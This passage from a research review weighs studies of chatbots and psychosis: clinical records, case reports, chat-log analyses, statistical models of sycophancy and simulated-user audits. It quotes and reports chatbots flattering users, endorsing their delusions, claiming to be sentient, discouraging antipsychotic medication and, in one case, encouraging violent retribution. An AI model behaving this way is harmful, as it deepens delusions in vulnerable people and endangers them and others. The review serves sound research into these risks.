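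A chatbot would be a catalyst if it brought on psychosis in a person who was otherwise unlikely to develop it. Torous says this is very hard to prove, but he is comfortable calling it very rare. The difficulty of proof weakens his claim that it is rare, because there would be few proven cases even if many had occurred.

The count of three also depends on how the raters distinguished catalyst from amplifier. In the interview, Torous reserves the amplifier role for patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. Seventeen of the Vanderbilt patients were in their first episode, and only ten patients fell outside the amplifier group, so at least seven of the 18 amplifier patients could not have had such a history. The Vanderbilt raters evidently counted early, undiagnosed symptoms as existing ones. The case of Dana, the invented user who suspected her former manager, could go into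 either category, depending on whether a psychiatrist would have called her suspicion in March a symptom.

Cases in which a chatbot coauthored a patient's story may be absent because clinicians' notes seldom record who added which part over several weeks. A note may record that ChatGPT agreed with the patient, but without the chat log, a chatbot that helped create the story looks like one that only amplified it.

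### The Danish records

Before the Vanderbilt study, Østergaard, the Danish psychiatrist who had warned about chatbots in 2023, ran a similar search with his colleagues Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen. They searched 10.7 million notes on 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT suggested. They found these terms in 181 notes on 126 patients, and judged the notes on 38 of these patients compatible with harm from chatbot use.

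Delusions were the most common problem, with 11 patients, followed by suicidality or self-harm with six and eating disorders with five. Mania, compulsions, depression, anxiety and other problems each affected fewer than five, and privacy rules kept the researchers from giving exact numbers. Their criteria for counting a patient were looser than those the Vanderbilt group later used. They could count a patient whose delusion was about a chatbot, or who had asked one about suicide methods. Asking about suicide methods shows that a patient is in a dangerous state of mind, but not that the chatbot worsened it.

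The 38 patients are 0.07 percent of the total. This matches OpenAI's weekly figure only by coincidence, as the two percentages are unrelated. The closest Danish figure to compare with Vanderbilt's 0.013 percent is the 0.02 percent with delusions. The comparison is still loose, because the Danish search stopped ten months earlier and would have missed a note that mentioned only Gemini or "AI".

The researchers also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed good for their mental health, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely, and 20 who used them for practical tasks. Clinicians have more reason to record problems than harmless use, so the counts of 38 for harm and 32 for benefit do not show that harm outweighs benefit.

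In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 patients the "tip of the iceberg". He attributes part of the rise in such notes to staff becoming more aware of chatbots. He also argues that "we now know enough" to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, although he and his colleagues stress that their study doesn't establish cause and effect. A psychiatrist can reasonably advise caution without proof of causation, but 32 patients seemed to benefit, which is a reason to ask what a patient uses a chatbot for before advising against it.

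### Two patients and their chat logs

A few case reports quote what the chatbot wrote. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. He slept about five hours in total over six nights. He talked at length with ChatGPT (then running GPT-4o) and became convinced that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it. About a week after the event, his partner and a friend went with him to an emergency department in London, and doctors later detained him under mental health law.

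He gave the doctors a transcript that starts after the drug use and continues into the emergency department. When he asked whether he had "completed life", ChatGPT answered that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania is, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". It said he was in hospital because systems "react instead of understand". It also told him to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. Read alone, those last replies could suggest that ChatGPT had a steadying influence. The transcript contains no request for flattery, but he may have made one in another chat that the doctors didn't see.

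Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of the episode. The best evidence that ChatGPT made a difference is that it discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused the drug in the emergency department. But he might have refused it without that advice, since he stopped taking it against medical advice weeks later, after his care team had restricted his chatbot use. His recovery doesn't isolate the chatbot's effect either, because his care plan combined the instruction "no ChatGPT" with medication, sleep, therapy and a break from psychedelics.

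Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a patient who fell ill twice, which allows a rough comparison between the two episodes. She was a 26-year-old medical professional with depression and anxiety who took a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. After 36 hours without sleep, she began using GPT-4o to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. She urged it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned that it could not replace him, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, where her delusions resolved with medication.

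Three months later she had stopped the antipsychotic, resumed the stimulant and was again short of sleep. By then ChatGPT ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". She became delusional again, but this time the ideas arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that the second episode supports the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental, but they conclude from the log that the chatbot "clearly" helped form the delusions in the first. Both could be right, because a person who has already had a psychotic episode may relapse with less provocation. The second episode therefore doesn't show that she would have had the first without GPT-4o's encouragement.

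Neither patient was sleeping properly. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with mania who wasn't either. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months before she came to hospital, and she later said she used to stay up for five hours at night talking to the chatbot. She had a family history of mood disorder, a probable viral illness and a habit of drinking energy drinks, and her doctors later diagnosed bipolar disorder. A chatbot could contribute to mania by keeping someone awake, even if all its replies were sensible, but her long nights may also have been an early symptom of the mania.

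There are fewer published cases than there appear to be. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) describes 35 publications as clinical cases, but one is a survey of 1,004 Chinese students, another is the Danish records study, and others contain no patients. One of the real patients is a 19-year-old whose psychosis seemed to resist treatment until his doctors learned that a chatbot had supported his fear of medication and he had stopped taking his pills. He improved when they switched him to long-acting injections, taught him about his illness and helped him rebuild contact with other people. Chatbot advice against medication is one of the easier contributions to investigate, because doctors can compare the dates of the advice and the missed doses.

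### The 185 accounts collected by the Human Line Project

People who never reach a psychiatrist are missing from all these records. Some of them, and many of their relatives, filled in an online form from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe chatbots have harmed them. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues analyzed the responses from August 2025 to early February 2026 in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026). After removing duplicates and unusable entries, they had 95 first-hand accounts and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

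Raters with clinical experience judged that delusions were present in 102 of the 185 accounts (55.1 percent). Fifty of those 102 accounts (49 percent) described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. Grandiose beliefs, such as having a special mission, appeared 1.7 times as often as persecutory ones, and Morrin and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might be the reason. This is plausible, since flattery is more likely to make people feel important than afraid. The group did not have the chats, so the 49 percent reflects what people remembered and chose to mention.

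The raters often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for the matches that two raters would produce by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of accounts on which the raters agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For delusions, the raters agreed on 70.8 percent of accounts and kappa was 0.52, which is usually considered moderate. How firmly someone held a belief is hard to judge from a few paragraphs written afterwards.

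Four accounts, all second-hand, described a death by suicide, and the raters agreed on every one. Five described harm to others. The raters agreed 93.5 percent of the time on this category, but so few accounts mentioned such harm that about 91 percent agreement would be expected by chance, so kappa was only 0.27. A third rater settled the disagreements, but the figure of five is still uncertain. These counts cannot be used to estimate how often such harms occur, since people filled out the form because they believed a chatbot had done harm.

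In one year, a forensic psychiatrist at UC Davis Health in Sacramento evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges. For two of them, chatbot use had intensified their delusions before the crime, according to Becker's Behavioral Health. The group is small and comes from one psychiatrist's practice, but it does include people whose cases had nothing to do with chatbots.

First-hand and second-hand accounts differ so much that the combined percentages can mislead:

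| Feature | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Social isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Suspected first mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

Morrin and colleagues offer two explanations for the higher rates of lost insight and unusual beliefs in the second-hand accounts. People who have lost insight may not recognize their beliefs as delusions, and relatives may write in only about the most serious cases. The form's design probably matters too, because it asked relatives directly whether the person had become isolated but did not ask them about earlier diagnoses. The raters therefore had little information for judging whether an illness was new, and their agreement on that question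 was low (kappa 0.35). More than half of the first-hand accounts (54.7 percent) mentioned a previous psychiatric diagnosis. Users are probably the better source for what the chatbot wrote, since many relatives never saw the conversations.

### Did GPT-4o cause a rise in cases?

Cases in both the Vanderbilt records and the Human Line accounts cluster in time in a way that might point to GPT-4o. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases entered the records after OpenAI released the model in May 2024. An earlier version of the study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, included this among its main conclusions and called the model "more sycophantic". The published version adds that the study's design cannot establish causation.

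About 23 of the study's 40 months came after the release, so 16 cases would have fallen in that period if cases had been spread evenly. The monthly rate was about four and a half times as high after the release as before it, but ChatGPT use grew at least as fast. The number of messages rose nearly sixfold between June 2024 and June 2025, according to figures reported by TechSpot. Nobody knows whether use among Vanderbilt's patients grew at the same pace, but if it did, that growth could explain the whole increase in cases. Clinicians were also becoming more likely to ask about chatbots. Only 15 of the 28 patients' notes named ChatGPT, so some of the other patients may have used a different company's product.

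As evidence of sycophancy, Bergson and colleagues cite only OpenAI's post about the short-lived update of April 2025, 11 months after GPT-4o's release. That post is not evidence about the whole period, although the transcripts in the two case reports suggest that the ordinary versions of GPT-4o may well have been sycophantic too.

In the Human Line accounts, 86 people said when the harm began, and most gave dates between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI introduced memory across chats in April, the same month as the sycophantic update, but add that growing use might explain the pattern. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* puts ChatGPT at under 400 million weekly users in January 2025 and nearly 800 million by August. The form also began collecting accounts in August, after months of press stories about chatbots and delusions, when the cases freshest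 in people's minds would have started that spring or summer.

If growth in use were the whole explanation, new cases should have kept rising after September 2025, but if a more agreeable model were responsible, they should have fallen once OpenAI replaced it. The accounts can't show which explanation is right, because the data end in early February 2026 and many people whose trouble began that winter would not yet have written in. A better test would compare how often users of GPT-4o and users of other models developed problems during the same months, after accounting for differences between the two groups. OpenAI has records of which model each user used, but it would need to link them to health records to count the illnesses.

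## Full transcripts from people who were harmed

The Human Line Project has collected chat logs as well as written accounts and, with the users' consent, has given some of the logs to researchers. A Stanford-led group obtained logs from 19 people, partly through the project, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) classifies what those messages contain. A preprint of the same title (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) gives the methods in detail.

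From September 2025 to January 2026, the researchers used an online survey to recruit volunteers for a study of whether chatbots sometimes cause harm unintentionally. Journalists also referred people whose stories they had investigated. The researchers excluded logs in languages other than English, files that were hard to parse, and logs in which they saw no evidence of delusions. All 19 logs contain delusional material because the researchers selected for it.

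One user's log has 121,415 messages, 31 percent of the total, while five users contributed a single conversation each, the shortest with 125 messages. Most of the reported percentages are averages across participants, so that the heaviest users don't dominate the results. Ten users talked mostly with GPT-4o and one mostly with GPT-5. The files from the other eight don't identify the model.

Nine logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved the idea that AI is sentient. Six users developed rituals, such as a special greeting to verify that they had reached "their" chatbot. One user was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character and fell in love with it. When another user showed the chatbot articles that contradicted its claims to be sentient, the chatbot dismissed them. A different user came to believe that OpenAI was committing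 genocide against sentient AI and that OpenAI's employees had to be killed. This user died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

Some of these logs help establish who introduced an idea, a question the Gavalas case left open. One user became convinced they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. According to Moore and colleagues, that belief grew out of the chatbot's erroneous explanation of physics, so at least in that log, the chatbot did more than repeat the user's ideas.

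### Labeling the messages

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up a list of 53 codes, or labels for things a message might contain. They cut these to 28 over three rounds of testing. The codes cover sycophancy, delusional content, the relationship between user and chatbot, the user's mental health, and suicide or violence. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read each message along with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. The threshold for a match was seven for most codes, and nine for those on suicide and violence and a few others.

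To check Gemini's labels, three members of the team labeled each of 560 messages without seeing Gemini's answers. For each code, they took ten messages that Gemini had flagged and ten chosen at random. Agreement between Gemini and the majority of raters (kappa 0.57) was nearly as high as agreement among the raters themselves (0.61). But the raters had helped write the codes, so outsiders might have agreed less.

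The random half of the check is the better guide to how Gemini performed on the logs as a whole. There, the raters thought a code applied in 25 cases. Gemini found 19 of these and wrongly flagged 30 others. Its reliability also varied greatly from code to code:

| Code | Share of that speaker's messages (average across users) | Gemini's flags that raters confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
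| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| Chatbot encourages or facilitates violence | 0.1% | 3 of 10 |

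The last column is rough because it is based on only 20 messages per code, but it casts doubt on some of the percentages. If raters confirmed only 4 in 13 flags for grand significance across all the logs, the true share would be about 12 percent instead of 37.5. The human raters often disagreed with each other about that code too, so it may be too vague for anyone to apply reliably.

### Flattery, delusion and claims of sentience

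Moore and colleagues report that the chatbots displayed sycophancy in more than 70 percent of their messages, though the preprint says more than 80 percent in another place. Their definition of sycophancy covers a lot of ordinary behavior, including merely restating what the user said, which a good counselor also does, or saying that the user is on the right track. From their reading, the researchers also describe a more worrying pattern, in which a chatbot would rephrase and extend the user's idea, then tell the user that the idea had grand implications and that they were unique.

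More than 45 percent of all messages showed some sign of delusional content, but this category is also broad. It includes mystical themes such as "awakening" and false claims by the chatbot about what it can do. Under the narrower codes in the table, chatbots endorsed delusions about twice as often as users did. This does not mean the chatbots led users into the delusions, because Gemini could easily label a chatbot's long endorsement and miss a user's short one. For example, a user may reply only "yes, exactly" after a chatbot writes five paragraphs laying out the user's own theory.

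The results on sentience are the most reliable, since raters confirmed 13 of the 14 flags they checked. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise represented itself as sentient. All 19 users treated it as a person. These claims matter because many of the delusions were about the chatbot itself. A user who wonders whether the chatbot is conscious is likely to ask it, and a reply that it feels something becomes the user's best evidence that it is.

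### Romantic talk and long conversations

Fifteen of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, and all 19 expressed friendship. Moore and colleagues report that after a user's romantic message, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

Those numbers compare odds, so they sound larger than they are. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Chatbots expressed romantic interest in 45,086 of roughly 209,500 messages, or 21.5 percent. The chance of at least one such message in any three, by the preprint's method, is 1 − (1 − 0.215)³, or about 52 percent. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises that chance to about 89 percent, which is less than double.

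Even this increase may not be entirely due to the user's message. Romantic messages made up 21.5 percent of all chatbot messages, but the average share per user was only 9.1 percent, so the romantic messages were concentrated in some of the longest logs. A user's romantic message usually comes from one of those logs, where the chatbot's next few messages were likely to be romantic anyway.

The researchers also found that romantic messages from either side predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long. For messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience, the rest was over 50 percent longer. They fitted the equation

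log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (fraction of conversation completed)

and read the effect of a code from β₁. The trouble lies in the last term. Halfway through a conversation, the number of messages remaining is simply half its total length. Comparing messages at the same fraction therefore amounts to comparing whole conversations, and the result says only that romantic messages tend to occur in long ones. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking. But people who had already settled in for the night may also have been the ones who got around to romance. Moore and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, though they later suggest that chatbots' "conversation tactics" may be leading to excessive use.

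### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Because these messages are so sensitive, two of the researchers read every one that Gemini had flagged as expressing a user's suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicide flags but only 82 of the 133 violence flags, so more than a third of the violence flags were false alarms. They checked only flagged messages, so the results don't show how many Gemini missed. It could easily have missed a message that referred to suicide in euphemisms.

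Moore and colleagues then looked at what the chatbot wrote within the next three messages. A reply could count under more than one heading.

| Within three messages, the chatbot | After suicidal thoughts (69) | After violent thoughts (82) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the act | 9.9% | 33.3% |

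For suicidal thoughts, discouragement includes referring the user to outside help. In the published version, chatbots encouraged violence in 33.3 percent of cases. One passage in the preprint gives this figure as 17 percent, which appears to be the rate of discouragement instead.

This figure is alarming but uncertain. The two researchers verified what the users wrote, but Gemini labeled the chatbots' replies. In the separate check, raters confirmed only three of ten flags for encouraging violence. If the same share held here, the true figure would be about 10 percent. It is probably higher, since a reply that directly follows a real threat is more likely to be about real violence than a flagged message elsewhere in the logs. Raters also confirmed only three of ten flags for discouraging violence, so the chatbots may have discouraged it even less often than the table suggests.

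In at least one case, a chatbot clearly encouraged violence. A user who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend wrote that he would find a way to kill the people there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted retribution, carry it out with her beside him.

Only two of the 19 users sent five or more violent messages, and only three sent five or more suicidal ones. The percentages therefore depend heavily on how a chatbot responded to a few people, and are weak evidence of how chatbots respond to violent thoughts in general. Moore told Futurism that such exchanges were "edge cases" among the users, but that the failures were still "obviously concerning".

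Many participants went through repeated crises while messaging with the chatbot. Moore and colleagues conclude that giving people a crisis line number may not work for everyone, and suggest that human responders could join flagged chats directly. OpenAI counted many referrals in Adam Raine's conversations, which also suggests that referrals do not work for everyone.

### A model of who influences whom

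These counts don't show whether the chatbots made the users more delusional. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to find out with a statistical model of the same 19 people's logs. They reduced each log to a sequence of yes-or-no labels for whether each message endorsed a delusion, then measured how well earlier labels predicted the next one.

In the model, a delusional message can have an influence along four paths: from chatbot to user, from user to chatbot, from the user to the user's own later messages, and from the chatbot to its own later messages. Each path has a running total, z, that rises when a delusional message arrives and then decays. For a user's message, the model adds up two of these:

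log[p / (1 − p)] = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here p is the probability that the message endorses a delusion. The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. α is the user's baseline, z₁ is the running total from the chatbot's messages and z₂ the one from the user's own, and the coefficients β₁ and β₂ set how strongly each counts. A second equation of the same form covers the chatbot's messages. Each running total follows the rule

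z(new) = e^(−λ) × [z(old) + u]

where u is the number of delusional messages that have just arrived along that path, and λ is the rate of decay. The half-life, the number of turns it takes for half the influence to fade, is ln(2)/λ. Turns are counted for the speaker on the receiving end only, and every total starts again from zero in a new conversation.

| Path | Coefficient β | Half-life (turns) | Effect on the next message (β × e^(−λ)) | Average effect across the logs |
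| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 1.09 |

Suppose Dana, the invented user from the first section, behaves like the model's average participant. Her baseline is −2.98 on the log-odds scale, a probability of 4.8 percent. The chatbot now endorses a delusion. The coefficient for this is 1.25, but under the rule above, the influence decays once before Dana's next message. The decay rate on this path is 0.86, so z is e^(−0.86), or 0.42, and the chatbot's message adds 1.25 × 0.42 = 0.53 to her baseline. The chance that Dana's next message endorses a delusion rises to 7.9 percent, rather than the 15 percent that the full coefficient would give. If neither of them endorses a delusion again, the chance falls to 6.0 percent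 at the message after that.

If the chatbot endorses a delusion in every reply, the effects add up to only about 0.92, which brings Dana to 11 percent. Her own messages matter more in the long run because their influence fades more slowly. After a long series of only delusional messages, they add about 3.0, which brings her to 50 percent even if the chatbot endorses nothing. If the chatbot also endorsed a delusion every time, she would be at 72 percent. On these estimates, an agreeable chatbot makes little difference to someone who isn't delusional but considerably affects someone already at 50 percent.

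Mehta and colleagues conclude that users influence chatbots strongly but briefly, while chatbots influence users more weakly but for longer, though half of the chatbots' influence is gone in less than one turn. Over all later turns combined, one delusional message from the user adds about 1.6 to the chatbot's log-odds, and one from the chatbot adds about 0.9 to the user's. The chatbot-to-user path still has the higher average in the last column, mostly because chatbots endorsed delusions nearly twice as often. The uncertainty ranges for the two averages overlap, so the model can't be used to tell which side influenced the other more.

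The largest average effect by far is the chatbot's influence on itself, which Mehta and colleagues compare to a flywheel. This is plausible, since a language model bases each reply partly on its earlier ones. The estimates suggest that developers, who usually check whether a chatbot avoids a bad reply, should also check whether it can recover after giving one. Opening a new conversation might stop the effect, but Mehta and colleagues assume that all influence ends there, so their analysis can't test whether it does. That assumption is doubtful, because ChatGPT's memory feature can carry information into a new conversation, and users also remember earlier ones.

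### Prediction and cause

To test whether the chatbots influenced the users, Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot-to-user path and fitted the model again. They compared the two versions by log-likelihood, a measure of how probable each version makes the observed labels. It was −128,698.67 with the path and −130,192.91 without it. The likelihood ratio statistic, which is twice the difference, is about 2,988. If the path had no effect, the statistic would typically be around 3, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

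The statistic is large mostly because the dataset is large. The two-way model gave the correct label a probability about 0.8 percent higher on average across the roughly 181,000 user messages. That is a small gain per message, but most messages in the logs were not delusional, so the path had little to explain.

The test establishes Granger causality, which means that the past of one series improves predictions of another beyond what the other's own past provides. Mehta and colleagues warn that this can be misleading when something unmeasured drives both series, and in these logs that could happen in at least three ways.

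The first is the slow course of an illness. The dated logs span 346 to 1,006 days, but the model uses one fixed baseline for each user throughout. Suppose Dana was well in the winter and psychotic in the summer. The chatbot's delusional messages would cluster in the summer because she was bringing it delusional ideas then, and they would help predict hers even if she ignored its replies. Her own recent messages would account for some of this pattern, but not necessarily all.

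Labeling errors can also distort the results. Gemini caught about 80 percent of the user messages that human raters considered delusional, and a third of its flags on user messages were wrong. These rates match those from the earlier study's 20-message check, so they are rough. Dana may hint at a delusion that Gemini misses, and the chatbot may then spell it out in a reply that Gemini flags. If Dana then states the delusion openly, the model will treat the chatbot as its source, even though Dana had the idea first.

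Gemini also read each message together with the three before it. If Dana writes "that's it!" after a delusional reply, Gemini can label her message delusional because of what the chatbot wrote. That label may be right, but it can make the two series correlate even if Dana's beliefs haven't changed. The labels describe what people typed, and a user might express agreement without much conviction. Mehta and colleagues warn against using the labels to diagnose or screen people, or to restrict accounts automatically.

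An experiment could settle the matter by varying the chatbot's replies, but Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to try to bring on delusional episodes like these. Researchers have instead built Bayesian models of sycophancy and tests such as *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which replays parts of these logs to other chatbots. The influence model also can't show whether pushing back helps, because it records only whether a message endorsed a delusion and so counts both a careful correction and an unrelated message as zero.

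### What a sample chosen for harm leaves out

Stanford's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’* says that these spirals led to ruined relationships and careers. The study can't support that causal claim, and the preprint describes its findings as correlations. The 19 people volunteered, or their relatives or journalists put them forward, because something had gone wrong. Like the court cases, the study does not compare them with unharmed users. If the same chatbots also praised unharmed users in 65 percent of messages, the amount of praise would not distinguish the two groups.

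Choosing logs this way probably also made the influence model's estimate for the chatbot, 1.25, higher than it would be for users in general. Some users must have dropped a strange idea on reflection, even though a chatbot had endorsed it. In their logs, the chatbot's delusional messages would predict little about what the user wrote next. But those users had no reason to join a support group, and the researchers would have excluded their logs if they contained no evidence of delusions.

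People who are still convinced are also likely to be missing, since they are unlikely to report their conversations as harmful. The logs also show only what happened in the chat. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, interviewed nine people from an online community for those who have been through such spirals. Moore and colleagues report that many of their participants also gave interviews, and that their accounts matched the logs. Interviewees described rejecting concerns from people around them, including family. Those arguments took place outside the chat, so a researcher with only the log would see the chatbot agreeing and might never learn that anyone had objected.

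## Mathematical models and simulated conversations

Researchers can calculate how a flattering chatbot would affect an idealized user, or have a program play the user and study the chatbot's replies. Neither method puts anyone at risk. The calculation can show that a proposed mechanism is possible, and the simulations show how particular chatbots answer someone who seems to be in trouble.

### A rational user and a chatbot that picks its facts

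Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether sycophancy could mislead someone who reasons perfectly. Their imaginary user starts out undecided between a true belief and a false one. In each round she states an opinion, and the more confident she is in a belief, the more likely she is to state it. The chatbot receives two relevant facts and replies with one claim. She then updates her confidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

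An impartial chatbot reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic one makes whichever claim will most raise her confidence in the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent the claim. It does not aim to persuade her of any particular view.

Suppose Dana, the invented user from earlier sections, is 50 percent sure that her former manager is warning other employers about her, and suppose she is wrong. A rejection within the hour would support her suspicion, and an invitation to an interview would count against it. In the settings Chandra and colleagues used, a fact supports a belief with probability 3/5 if the belief is true and 2/5 if it is false. Bayes' rule then says

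new odds = old odds × P(fact if the suspicion is true) / P(fact if the suspicion is false)

so each supporting fact multiplies Dana's odds by 1.5 and each opposing fact divides them by 1.5. Once she has heard twelve more supporting facts than opposing ones, her odds are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, which is 99.2 percent confidence. Chandra and colleagues treat 99 percent as the level at which someone might act dangerously on a false belief.

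The chatbot can strengthen Dana's false suspicion using only true facts. Because the suspicion is false, only 40 percent of the facts support it. But in each round the sycophantic chatbot chooses between two facts and reports one that supports her suspicion if it can. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (3/5)², or 64 percent. If Dana voices her suspicion in 44 rounds, she will typically hear roughly 28 supporting facts and 16 opposing ones.

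| How the chatbot picks | How Dana thinks it picks | Supporting and opposing facts | Her confidence in the false suspicion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | At random | 18 and 26 | 4% |
| Whatever agrees with her | At random | 28 and 16 | 99% |
| Whatever agrees with her | Whatever agrees with her | 28 and 16 | 0.5% |

Dana hears the same facts in the last two rows. If she knows how the chatbot picks facts, she infers from each opposing fact that the chatbot had no supporting one to offer, so she gives opposing facts much more weight, and the 16 opposing facts outweigh the 28 supporting ones.

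In the full model, Dana sometimes states the opposite opinion, and the chatbot then supports that opinion. If the chatbot always selects facts but never lies, most of what she hears favors the suspicion only once she is more than about 71 percent sure of it. Three supporting facts in a row at the start would take her from 50 to 77 percent, past that point, so luck in the first few rounds matters a lot. In the simulations, all users started at 50 percent, but some became nearly certain of the truth and others of the falsehood.

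Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, hardly any users reached 99 percent confidence in the false belief. With a chatbot that was sycophantic in every round and could invent facts, half of them did. Even sycophancy in one round out of ten raised the rate significantly. A chatbot that invented facts at random, whatever the user had said, also misled some users, but generally fewer. Restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true facts lowered the rate but did not eliminate the problem.

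They then simulated a user who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic but had to infer from its replies how often. She did far better. When the chatbot was sycophantic in 10 to 50 percent of rounds, she still went wrong more often than with an impartial one, but above that level she could tell from its replies that it was sycophantic. A chatbot limited to true facts misled her more often than one that made up facts, probably because it is harder to notice that true facts have been selectively chosen.

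Her risk is small, though, because of Bayes' rule. When the suspicion is false and she has the right model of the chatbot, the odds she gives the suspicion stay at 1 to 1 on average. Since odds are never negative, they can reach 99 to 1, or 99 percent certainty, in at most about 1 percent of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. Chandra and colleagues are right that a small rate still means many people among a billion users. But the high rates in the model come from a user who calculates perfectly while wrongly believing that the chatbot picks its facts at random.

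Many real users may well believe something like that, and those who don't may fail to correct for a chatbot's flattery. Chandra and colleagues cite Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose delusional spirals the press covered widely. Both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiraling.

The model also assumes that the chatbot is Dana's only source, so nobody else can challenge the idea. It counts every fact as independent evidence, even when the chatbot is repeating a point, and Dana starts at 50 percent. If she started at 1 in 1,000, she would need 29 more supporting facts than opposing ones instead of 12, and she would almost never bring up the idea, so the chatbot would rarely get to support it. The model is therefore better at explaining how people become convinced of something they already suspect than how they come to take a bizarre idea seriously. It also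 isn't fitted to any data, unlike the influence model that Mehta and colleagues fitted to real logs, so we can't use it to estimate how often this happens.

### How a simulated-user test works

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test. Three psychiatrists wrote 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as validation of a belief or permission for something risky. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played each user. The team told it to stay in character and steer the chatbot toward a clinically relevant failure, without asking outright for instructions for self-harm or violence. Each conversation ended when Claude classified the attempt as successful, or after ten exchanges.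 Another model then scored the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk. The team tested nine chatbots three times with each profile, for a total of 810 conversations.

Other researchers use a fixed script, so that every chatbot receives the same messages. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), the scripted user moves through phases, from the first strange ideas to a fixed belief and withdrawal from other people. Using the same script makes the comparison fair, but the user deteriorates even if the chatbot gives excellent advice. If a language model plays the user instead, its messages can change in response to the advice, but they also differ from one chatbot to the next.

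The scoring is hard to check. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 27 clinicians supplied 488 ratings of single exchanges. The correlation between a clinician's rating and the automated one was 0.49, compared with only 0.41 between two clinicians. The team reasonably concludes that the automated ratings are at least as reliable as a clinician's. But clinicians agreed only loosely about which replies were worrying, so a score for a single reply means little. Agreement was better (0.73) when one of the team's psychiatrists and the program rated whole conversations.

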